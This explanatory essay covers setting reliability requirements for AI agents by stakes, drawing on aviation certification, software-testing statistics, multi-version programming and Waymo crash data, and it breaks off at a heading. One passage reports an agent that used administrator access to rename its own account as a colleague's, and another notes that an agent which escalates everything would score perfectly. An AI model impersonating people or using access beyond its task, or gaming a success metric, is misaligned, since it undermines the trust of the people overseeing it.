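# Setting reliability requirements for AI agents at different levels of stakes

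## What a reliability requirement consists of

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps by taking actions, such as calling software tools. A program that looks up a customer's order, compares it with the shop's refund policy and sends the money is an agent, while a chatbot that only explains the policy is not. The boundary is loose, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, notes that no agreed definition exists and settles for "an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions".

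A reliability requirement limits how often a defined failure may occur per unit of use, under stated conditions and with a stated degree of confidence. An organisation needs one when it lets an agent act without a person checking each step, because some errors will then take effect before anyone sees them. Whoever writes the requirement has to choose whether to limit the average error rate or rare, severe errors, and whether to cover a broad class of systems or one particular use. They also have to judge whether a limit on a single step is still useful when an agent takes a hundred steps in sequence.

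The idea comes from engineering, where reliability is the chance that a system does its job without failing, over a given period and in given conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that this definition assumes people can recognize a failure, know what demands the system will meet, and can count on conditions staying the same. All three assumptions are doubtful for agents, because an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, nobody has a fixed list of what users will ask, and the software and data around the agent keep changing. The paper keeps the definition and treats these difficulties as a reason to specify its terms precisely.

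### The five parts

A usable requirement specifies the failure event, the rate, the unit of exposure, the conditions of use and the level of confidence required. One company has already had to settle a legal case over a published rate that left some of these out. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas firm whose software summarizes hospital patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is false or misleading output from a generative model. The Texas attorney general alleged that the figure was inaccurate and deceptive. Under the September 2024 settlement, Pieces must for five years either disclose what any such metric means and how the company calculates it, or have an independent auditor support the claim (WilmerHale, *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, 2024). The company denied wrongdoing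 (Fox, *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*).

Whether or not the advertised rate of one severe error in 100,000 was accurate, it lacked a unit. Pieces had announced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. If the unit is the summary, the rate allows up to 54 severe errors in 5.4 million summaries. If the unit is the single statement and each summary contains twenty, it allows up to 1,080.

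*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example of a complete requirement for an imagined customer-support system that answers billing questions. The operator accepts a given version of the system only if testing shows, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a failure of severity 3 or worse is below 2.5% in one billing-dispute conversation with a customer of a described kind. The threshold is hypothetical, but the wording matters because two assessors who have never met could run the same test from it.

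Of the five parts, the failure event takes the most work to define. Severity 3 in Zhao's example might cover materially wrong billing advice, disclosure of private account details, or a false report that the dispute is settled, but not an awkward phrase. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, want the definition to cover the process as well as the result, so that an unauthorised action is a failure even when the task ends well. They also count it as a success when an agent notices that its reasoning lacks support and escalates the case, handing it to a person instead of deciding it. That seems right, but an agent that escalates everything would then have a perfect record, so a requirement that counts escalation as success also needs a limit on how often the agent escalates. Someone also has to judge the outcomes. Zhao cites experiments in which people overlooked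 wrong answers from language models, particularly on hard questions, and warns that changing the judge can change the measured rate even if the service stays the same.

The error rate of a run can depend heavily on the unit used to count errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company whose task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, then fetch it and start a server. Logged in as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and contained 98 actions, two of which changed something outside the agent, both wrongly. The error rate was about 2% per action, but 100% per task or per outside change.

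Conditions of use matter because the same system fails at different rates for different people. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If 80% of a user's questions resembled the first set and 20% the second, about 84% of the answers would be correct. For a user with the opposite mix, the same model would get about 62% right. The conditions also include the model's version, its instructions, the documents it can search and its permissions. A change to any of these can invalidate the evidence of its reliability.

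The number of known defects does not determine the failure rate, because some defects cause failures far more often than others. In a study of nine large IBM software products, described by Zhao, about a third of the faults each surfaced on average once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of those would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that surfaces every five years would prevent 0.2. Pan and colleagues similarly complain that published AI incidents provide only counts, which nobody can convert into rates without a record of how much use produced them.

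### Stakes

How strict the limit should be depends on the stakes, meaning the size of the loss if an action goes wrong. This includes how severe the loss is, how reversible it is and how many people it affects. The commentary to the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, reproduced in Shift's *PILLAR 2*, gives companies nearly the same three dimensions, judging the severity of an impact by its "scale, scope and irremediable character". Aviation goes further and assigns a number to each grade of severity.

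An action can rank high on one dimension and low on another. Anthropic had its Claude model classify 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions of agents that customers had built on its models, and found that 0.8% of them, about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Its example is an email to a customer, which nobody can unsend but which usually does little harm. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic cautions that such averages can hide the riskiest uses.

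Reversibility is also easy to overrate, because restoring an agent does not undo its actions. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, and in 35 of them it would have been enough to return the agent's state to the moment before the error. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. In some current frameworks, restoring an agent from a checkpoint can make matters worse, because the agent may repeat an action that has already gone through, such as a payment.

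### When a review pays for itself

If money can express the stakes, a short calculation gives a threshold for when a person should look at an action before it takes effect. Let q be the probability that the action is wrong and L the loss if it is. Without review the expected loss is qL. A review costs c whether or not there is anything to find, and a reviewer who catches a fraction d of errors lets the rest through, so the expected cost with review is c + (1 − d)qL. Review is cheaper when

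c + (1 − d)qL < qL, which rearranges to q > c/(dL).

Suppose a review costs $5 and the reviewer catches every error. Reviewing an action that could lose $50 is worth the cost when the chance of error exceeds 10%. For an action that could lose $500,000, the threshold is 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. If the reviewer catches only half the errors, both thresholds double, to 20% and 1 in 50,000. This effect is small compared with that of the stakes, which change the threshold by a factor of 10,000.

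DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove a version of this in which escalating always avoids the error. An agent whose confidence matches its real accuracy minimises expected cost by escalating whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − c/L, and no other threshold does as well. They then measured the thresholds that eight language models use by default. The models predicted recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations. Each model saw how accurate a simple statistical rule was for that kind of case, then chose to act or escalate. GPT-5-mini became more likely to act than to escalate at an accuracy of about 53%, while other models were still more likely to escalate at 90%. Neither size nor model family predicted a model's threshold.

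Telling a model how much worse a wrong answer is than an escalation did not always help. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, was told that a wrong answer was four times as bad as an escalation, which makes 75% the correct threshold. It chose correctly in 63.9% of cases, against 62.0% without the information. With extended reasoning switched on as well, it reached 78.8%. Training on worked examples of the calculation brought it to almost 100% when it was given the accuracy figure and to about 84% when it was not. An organisation can therefore teach an agent the rule, but the agent still needs a good estimate of q.

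Rules of thumb can look wrong when checked against the formula. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that a medical agent escalate when its estimated chance of success drops below 0.9, and a summarising agent below 0.5. With a perfect reviewer, 0.9 is the right threshold only if a medical error costs ten times as much as a review. If a review costs $5, the error would cost $50, and few medical errors are likely to cost so little.

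The formula assumes that the reviewer checks the agent's work and never makes it worse. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, models a different arrangement, where a stronger model takes over the task and is right with probability s. At the last step, the agent should hand over when its own chance of error exceeds (1 − s) + c/L. This threshold never falls below 1 − s, however large L grows. If the stronger model errs 5% of the time, passing it a case that the agent gets wrong 1% of the time adds errors. The value of d also isn't constant, because a reviewer's workload can affect it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a human reviewer whose reliability drops as escalated cases pile up. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the agent would escalate nearly every case to that reviewer, which would lower d.

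The formula leaves out two things. First, it has a single L, although the party that pays for the review is often not the one that suffers the error. An operator who would bear only 1% of a $500,000 loss counts it as $5,000 and stops reviewing once the chance of error falls to 0.1%, which is 100 times the threshold for the full loss. Second, no payment could fully compensate the victim for some losses, such as death. One can still put a large number in place of L, and public bodies do value lives for budgeting, but the result then depends more on that number than on anything measured about the agent. It is more honest to limit the rate of such failures directly.

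### Average loss and the worst cases

Expected cost also treats many small losses and one large loss as interchangeable. Suppose agent A errs in 10% of its tasks and each error costs $10, while agent B errs in 0.01% of its tasks and each error costs $10,000. Both have an expected loss of $1 per task. Judged by average error rate, which counts every error equally, B looks a thousand times better.

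The two agents can also be compared by their average loss over the worst 1% of tasks. For A, every task in that group is a $10 error, so the average is $10. For B, only one in a hundred of those tasks is an error, but it costs $10,000, so the average is $100. The average loss in the worst given fraction of cases is called the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. It measures tail risk, the risk from rare but severe failures, and its value depends on the fraction chosen.

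| Tasks included in the average | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | $1 | $1 |
| Worst 10% | $10 | $10 |
| Worst 1% | $10 | $100 |
| Worst 0.01% | $10 | $10,000 |

A requirement based on CVaR has to fix the fraction in advance, because someone who dislikes B can always choose a fraction that makes it look unacceptable. Pan and colleagues expect most agent failures to be harmless and a few to be catastrophic, and they propose a simpler measure of risk, the probability of a violation times its average severity. For A and B, this product equals the expected loss, which is $1 for each, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

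Whether the difference should matter depends on who bears the losses. Over a million tasks, A makes 100,000 errors and B makes 100, and each agent's errors cost $1 million in total. A large firm that absorbs the full loss has little reason to prefer either agent. But if every error falls on a different customer, A costs 100,000 people $10 each, which is an annoyance, while B costs 100 people $10,000 each, and some of them may not recover. The average loss then describes the firm's position but not that of any customer.

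B's errors are also harder to detect in testing. In a test of 1,000 tasks, A will make about a hundred errors, while B has a 90% chance of making none.

### What a clean record proves

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the largest p for which that chance is at least 5%, so it solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large n, the solution is very close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

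Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged fellow surgeons to apply the rule when reporting keyhole operations with no catastrophic complications. None of the published series he collected included a vascular injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the size of the series, the results were still compatible with injury rates as high as 0.4% to 12%.

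*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same rule to AI test suites, which are collections of prompts meant to draw harmful output from a model. No harmful output in 520 prompts puts an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate, and none in 2,100, the largest suite it reviewed, lowers the bound to 0.14%. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would produce none in a suite of 313 about 73% of the time.

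Showing that an agent meets Zhao's 2.5% limit takes about 120 conversations without a failure, which can be done in an afternoon. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, the figure Pieces advertised, takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. An agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day would need 300 days, with somebody checking every outcome. For a rate of one in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives three billion runs. Testing alone cannot demonstrate very small failure rates, an old result in software engineering for which *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites Littlewood and Strigini (1993).

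Lowering the confidence level from 95% to 90% reduces the number of trials only modestly, since it replaces the 3 with about 2.3. *CORE-RL* (2026) requires about 45 episodes without a failure to certify a failure rate of 5% at 90% confidence. Failures have a larger effect. A single failure in the 1-in-100,000 case raises the number of trials from 300,000 to about 474,000, and the number grows very fast as the observed failure rate approaches the limit.

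The rule also applies to the review threshold. To stop reviewing actions that could lose $500,000, with a $5 review and a perfect reviewer, an operator has to know that q is below 1 in 100,000, which takes 300,000 clean trials. If checking each outcome costs as much as a review, the trials cost $1.5 million, or three times L. The multiple is the same at any stakes, because 3L/c trials at c each cost 3L. For the $50 action, 30 trials are enough, at a total cost of $150. The reviewed cases can serve as the trials, so the money is not wasted, but at high stakes the operator will be reviewing for a long time before it has enough evidence to stop.

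This calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 300,000 trials are 3,000 tasks repeated 100 times each, and the agent nearly always does the same thing each time it repeats a task. The evidence is then little stronger than 3,000 independent trials would provide, and the bound is closer to 1 in 1,000. Zhao adds that shared users, shared documents and earlier turns of a conversation can also correlate outcomes, and that more data cannot correct for tests that don't resemble real use.

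Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object to the rule of three. Their example is a new contrast dye for X-rays that has caused no serious reaction in 167 patients, which gives an upper bound of 1.8% under the rule. But the old dye caused reactions in 0.15% of patients. A doctor who initially expected the new dye to be similar, and was 95% sure that its rate was below 0.75%, should now expect a rate of 0.022%, with a 95% upper bound of 0.11%. They argue that the rule's bound is not a best estimate, and that using it as a cautious figure in later calculations can be reckless. One of the three had a newborn daughter who was the first to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule's upper bound as the test's false-alarm rate put the chance that she was ill at 1.8%, compared with 5.3%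 using a best estimate.

This is convincing when one person is making a decision with their own knowledge. But a requirement usually has to settle a matter between two parties, one of whom wants to sell or deploy the agent, and the prior belief is what they disagree about. The dye was reassuring largely because it resembled the old one. An agent with a new model may not resemble its predecessor, so a bound that assumes no resemblance either way is easier to agree on, even if it is often too pessimistic.

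### From one step to a hundred

An agent's task has many steps. The per-step error rate is the chance that one step goes wrong, and the end-to-end success rate is the chance that the whole task ends correctly. The simplest way to calculate the second from the first is to assume that the task needs every step and that each step succeeds independently of the others. If each step succeeds with probability p, a task of n steps then succeeds with probability p^n. At 99% per step, the end-to-end success rate is about 90% for 10 steps, falls below 50% at 69 steps, and is about 37% at 100.

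The formula can also convert a reliability requirement for the whole task into one for each step. An end-to-end success rate of P over n steps requires a per-step success rate of p = P^(1/n), so 99% over 100 steps requires about 99.99% per step. Dividing the task's acceptable failure rate by the number of steps approximates the acceptable failure rate per step, so 1% over 100 steps allows about one error per 10,000 steps.

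The formula is a baseline to test, and real chains of agent steps depart from it. Its result depends heavily on the assumption that steps fail independently. An agent that takes 100 steps per run, with a 1% error rate per step, would succeed in 99% of runs if all its errors fell in the same 1% of runs, but in none if every run contained exactly one error. The formula gives 37% in both cases. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they fail independently, because agents built on the same model tend to fail together. The problem is most serious when one agent checks another, since two agents that each miss 1% of errors jointly miss one in 10,000 only if their misses are independent.

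Testing single steps takes no less effort than testing whole tasks. By the rule of three, showing an error rate of at most 1 in 10,000 per step takes 30,000 steps without an error. Showing at least 99% success on the whole 100-step task takes 300 runs without a failure, which is also 30,000 steps. The runs must be independent of one another, but the steps within a run need not be.

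## Airliner certification and its failure-rate targets

Aviation has the best-known system for matching a permitted failure rate to the harm a failure would cause. Before a new type of airliner enters service, its maker must satisfy regulators that each dangerous system failure is rare enough. The main regulators are the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, describes one accepted way to comply, and its severity classes match those in EASA's equivalent guidance.

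The limits apply to failure conditions, such as the loss of all braking, which can result from one or more failures or errors. The manufacturer sorts each condition into one of five classes by its effect on the aircraft, the crew and everyone else.

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
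| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Because each class of failure has its own limit, a maker can't offset overly frequent catastrophic failures by reducing minor ones, as it could if only the average error rate were limited. Each limit is 100 times stricter than the one above it in the table, so expected harm would be the same at every limit if each class were also 100 times as harmful as the one before. The catastrophic class covers failures that would cause multiple fatalities, so one that would kill two people has the same limit as one that would kill 300.

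The FAA also prevents makers from understating a risk by choosing a favorable unit. Suppose a landing system fails dangerously in five of every billion landings, and the average flight lasts five hours. Averaged over the whole flight, the rate would be one in a billion per hour, which is at the limit. But the system can only cause harm during the landing, so the FAA has the maker divide by one hour instead of five, and the rate exceeds the limit. A developer could similarly understate an AI agent's risk by dividing its wrongful deletions by all its steps, most of which only read files.

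### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. By the FAA's account, the British Civil Aviation Authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly 10% of them to the design of aircraft systems. It concluded that system failures should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Analysing every hazard to check that total was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

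10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers because the resulting safety record has been acceptable. It warns that the numbers are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting one in a calculation is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA also plans to apply the figure to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas, although the assumption of a hundred failure conditions was made for large aircraft.

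Dividing a limit this way works even if the parts do not fail independently. The chance that at least one of 100 conditions occurs cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, however they are related. Dividing an agent's error limit among its steps is therefore safe even if the errors cluster. But the method requires a complete list of the ways to fail, because a condition missing from the list would have no share of the limit.

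The total can still be large across a fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a failure with a rate of one in a billion per hour has about a 10% chance of occurring at least once among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If all 100 conditions were at their limits, the same fleet would have about ten catastrophic failures on average.

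### Single failures and hidden ones

Besides meeting the numerical limit, an airliner must be designed so that no single failure would be catastrophic, however improbable that failure is. The maker has to assume that any one component will fail during any one flight. The FAA makes an exception for failures that any knowledgeable person would agree won't happen, but it doesn't accept a probability calculation as justification.

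A catastrophe should require at least two failures, which makes rates near one in a billion plausible. Two independent channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours would both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Multiplying the rates this way is valid only if the failures are independent, unlike the addition used to divide up the total. The FAA counts as a single failure any "set of failures that cannot be shown to be independent from each other", so a manufacturer that wants credit for a second channel has to show that the same cause won't disable both.

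A backup can also fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a standby pump fails unnoticed once in a million hours, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours. The chance that it is already broken when the main pump fails is then at most about 1 in 1,000, which is the limit the FAA sets when one further failure would be catastrophic. Checking every 10,000 hours instead would raise the maximum to about 1 in 100. An agent's safeguards need similar checks, because a broken filter can produce the same empty log as a working filter with nothing to catch.

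Pilots can count as a safeguard, but the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate how often they err. Analysts can assume that the crew responds correctly if a warning is recognisable and the response doesn't overload them. This sets d, the share of errors that a reviewer catches in the earlier review formula, to either 1 or 0. A value of 1 looks too generous for someone who approves hundreds of an agent's actions a day.

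### Why software has assurance levels instead

Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails because many similar pumps have worn out in service. Software, which doesn't wear out, fails when an input triggers a design fault that was there from the start, so its failure rate depends on the inputs it receives. Littlewood and Strigini note that the one-in-a-billion requirement for airliners excluded software faults.

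The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, and it allows manufacturers to rely on development assurance, a systematic process of finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and implementation. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, sets assurance levels based on how severe the consequences of a failure could be. Higher levels require more rigorous development, but an assurance level is not a measured failure rate.

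In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli explained in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* why testing could not establish such a rate. They considered a system allowed to fail in one of every billion ten-hour missions, a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours. The first failure would take on average about 114,000 years to appear with ten copies running continuously, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

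Fixing faults as they are found does not shorten testing enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Extending the trend, they estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by working out how much confidence a failure-free record justifies. An observer with no prior opinion, who has watched a system run for a given time without failure, should give it even odds of running for the same time again. To give it even odds of surviving a billion hours, that observer would therefore need to see it run for a billion hours without failure. Anyone who wants to claim even odds of surviving a million hours after testing for only 1,000 must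 essentially believe that claim before the test begins.

A good development process might justify believing that a new system is ultra-reliable, but the process usually has a short record. If it has produced an ultra-reliable system in all n previous uses, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten uses, that chance is 11/12, so there is about an 8% chance that the next system will not be ultra-reliable. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that somebody has verified the earlier successes.

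This pessimism has exceptions. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that if they only follow a standard in such a case, they may miss opportunities to reduce risk. Butler and Finelli themselves calculated that a system with one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. An agent that makes a few important decisions a day is closer to this system than to a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second. Someone or something must still judge whether each test passed. Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the main doubts then concern the simulation and the method of judging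 its results.

### Limits per hour and per demand

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control and protection systems, also links development practices to a system's importance. It defines safety integrity levels (SILs) on two scales. A system that controls a dangerous process continuously has a limit on failures per hour. A protection system, such as one that shuts down a reactor in an emergency, has a limit on failures per demand because it only has to work when something else has gone wrong.

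Converting a failure rate per demand into a rate over time requires knowing how often demands arise. A shutdown system that fails on 1 in 10,000 demands will fail in an emergency about once in 10,000 years if it faces one demand a year, and about once in 27 years if it faces one a day. An agent that steps in only when another system fails should likewise have a limit on failures per demand and an estimate of how often it will have to act.

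IEC 61508 has not settled what meeting one of its development levels proves. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that the standard's users still disagreed about how dependable a system must be if its developers followed the practices for its level. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter, from a failure probability of 1 in 10 million per demand for the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station to 1 in a billion for a newly proposed reactor.

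### Programs that fail together

Redundancy might get around the testing problem. In multi-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system takes the majority answer. If three programs each fail independently on one input in a million, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion.

Testing can't establish that programs fail independently either. Butler and Finelli imagine two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours, and that would fail together once in 10 billion hours if their failures were independent. Even if they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal a joint failure.

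In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, using programs that failed often enough to measure. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work together, and every program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

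Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if their failures were independent, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically valid but produces errors when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points can form a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

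Programs written entirely separately can still fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two programs each fail on 1% of inputs. If every input is equally hard, they fail together on 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that 2% of inputs are hard, that each program has a 50% chance of failing on those, and that neither fails on the rest. Each still fails on 1% of inputs, but they fail together on 0.5%, or 50 times as often. Littlewood and Strigini give this as one reason the failures of separately written versions are not independent.

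Supporters of multi-version programming criticised the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original claim covered only one application. They concluded that calculations based on independence could overstate the benefit of voting, but did not conclude that voting was useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students, and both findings held. The 48 programs that passed the acceptance test had 429 joint failures, against 115 expected. The programs were written in three languages, and Shape of Code counts at least 424 joint failures within each language. At least 416 of the 429 inputs must therefore have caused two or more programs in every language to fail, so changing the language did little to diversify the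 faults. Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and about 68% of the groups never failed. If failures had been independent, a group of three would have averaged fewer than one.

Pan and colleagues' warning about agents built on the same model also applies to different models that check one another. In a test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Choosing a better checker may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Looking for disagreement isn't dependable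 either, because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, a cross-check finds no contradiction when models make the same internally consistent error. Under the FAA's definition, the failures of an agent and of the model that checks it would count as a single failure until somebody showed otherwise.

### Applying the method to AI agents

Severity classes and top-down allocation carry over to AI agents. Suppose a company will accept one ruinous payment in 10 million tasks and identifies ten ways in which its agent could cause one. Each then gets a limit of 1 in 100 million. By the rule of three, showing that the agent meets that limit would take 300 million trials without a failure. But if a ruinous payment also has to pass a check in the bank's software, the company can allow the agent one such error in 10,000 tasks and the check one miss in 10,000 errors.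 Each then needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. The check must work independently of the agent, for instance by enforcing a fixed cap on payments, and its tests should use the kinds of errors that the agent makes.

Aviation's reliance on stable components is harder to reproduce for AI agents. An aircraft maker can cite the service history of similar equipment if it identifies the differences and explains why the history still applies. Any later modification must at least be assessed for its effect on the safety case. An agent's developer may replace the underlying model several times a year. Littlewood and Strigini observed that no convincing measure of similarity existed even for conventional software.

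An aircraft also operates within a defined range of conditions. The FAA publishes probabilities that manufacturers may use for outside conditions, such as 1 in 100 flights for a crosswind above 20 knots during take-off or landing. Nobody has a comparable table for the requests and documents an agent will encounter. Some of those may come from attackers, and the FAA's definition of external events excludes sabotage. A failure that occurs on one input in a billion is rare when inputs arrive by chance, but an attacker who finds that input can send it every time.

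The FAA exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from its numerical failure-rate limits because evacuations vary so much that it could not define scenarios in which a manufacturer might demonstrate a failure rate. It requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead. For an AI agent that reads whatever strangers send it, the equivalent would be to withhold the permissions it would need to take a catastrophic action.

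## Driverless taxis measured against human drivers

Driverless taxis are usually judged by whether they crash less often than human drivers, so the standard changes as people drive better or worse. Aviation instead has a fixed limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The best-documented driverless taxi service is Waymo, which Alphabet owns. It provides more than half a million rides a week with nobody at the wheel, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

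By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo puts their rate of crashes that injured anyone at 0.67 per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. Over the full distance, that is about 183 injury crashes instead of the 1,024 expected of human drivers. For crashes that caused serious injury or death, the reduction is 95%, or about three crashes instead of 58.

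Waymo decides whether new software is ready using a safety case, a documented argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It uses these crash statistics only afterwards, as a check.

### How the human benchmark is built

The benchmark starts from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, because dense areas have more crashes per mile.

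The next step corrects for unreported crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, but robotaxi operators must report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury. Waymo therefore adjusts the human injury rate upward. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower, instead of 82%.

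The human benchmark varies by location, with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rate is slightly higher in San Francisco (0.67) than in Phoenix (0.56), but it is 90% below the human benchmark in San Francisco and 71% below it in Phoenix. With a single national benchmark, the result would depend partly on which cities the company chose to serve.

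The crash rates for Waymo and human drivers must also use the same unit. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo counts its own cars in crashes, so the human figure must also count cars. US crashes reported to the police involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's figure with a count of crashes would make its cars look nearly twice as bad as they are.

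Some differences in driving conditions remain. Waymo can't adjust for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages, and its main cities get little snow. The 82% reduction is also an average, and the reduction varies widely by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404, a reduction of 96%. For front-to-rear collisions, the figures were 88 and 169, a reduction of 48%, and these collisions now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The comparison includes all crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

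### Outside checks

Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, applied it to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that an earlier paper, covering 7.1 million miles, found an 80% lower injury-crash rate. The estimate has barely changed since that earlier paper, while the mileage has grown 38-fold.

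Insurance claims provide a different kind of evidence because they depend partly on who was to blame. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

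The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study included all crashes serious enough to report to the police, many of them without injuries, which probably explains part of the difference from Waymo's figure of 82%. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was higher than the human rate, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but those figures cover a different outcome and run to June 2026, so both results can be right.

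None of this applies to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco and found that Waymo had a lower rate than human ride-hail drivers, while its rival Cruise had a significantly higher one. A reliability requirement that averaged over all driverless taxis would have let Waymo's record offset Cruise's.

### Why the same miles prove less about deaths

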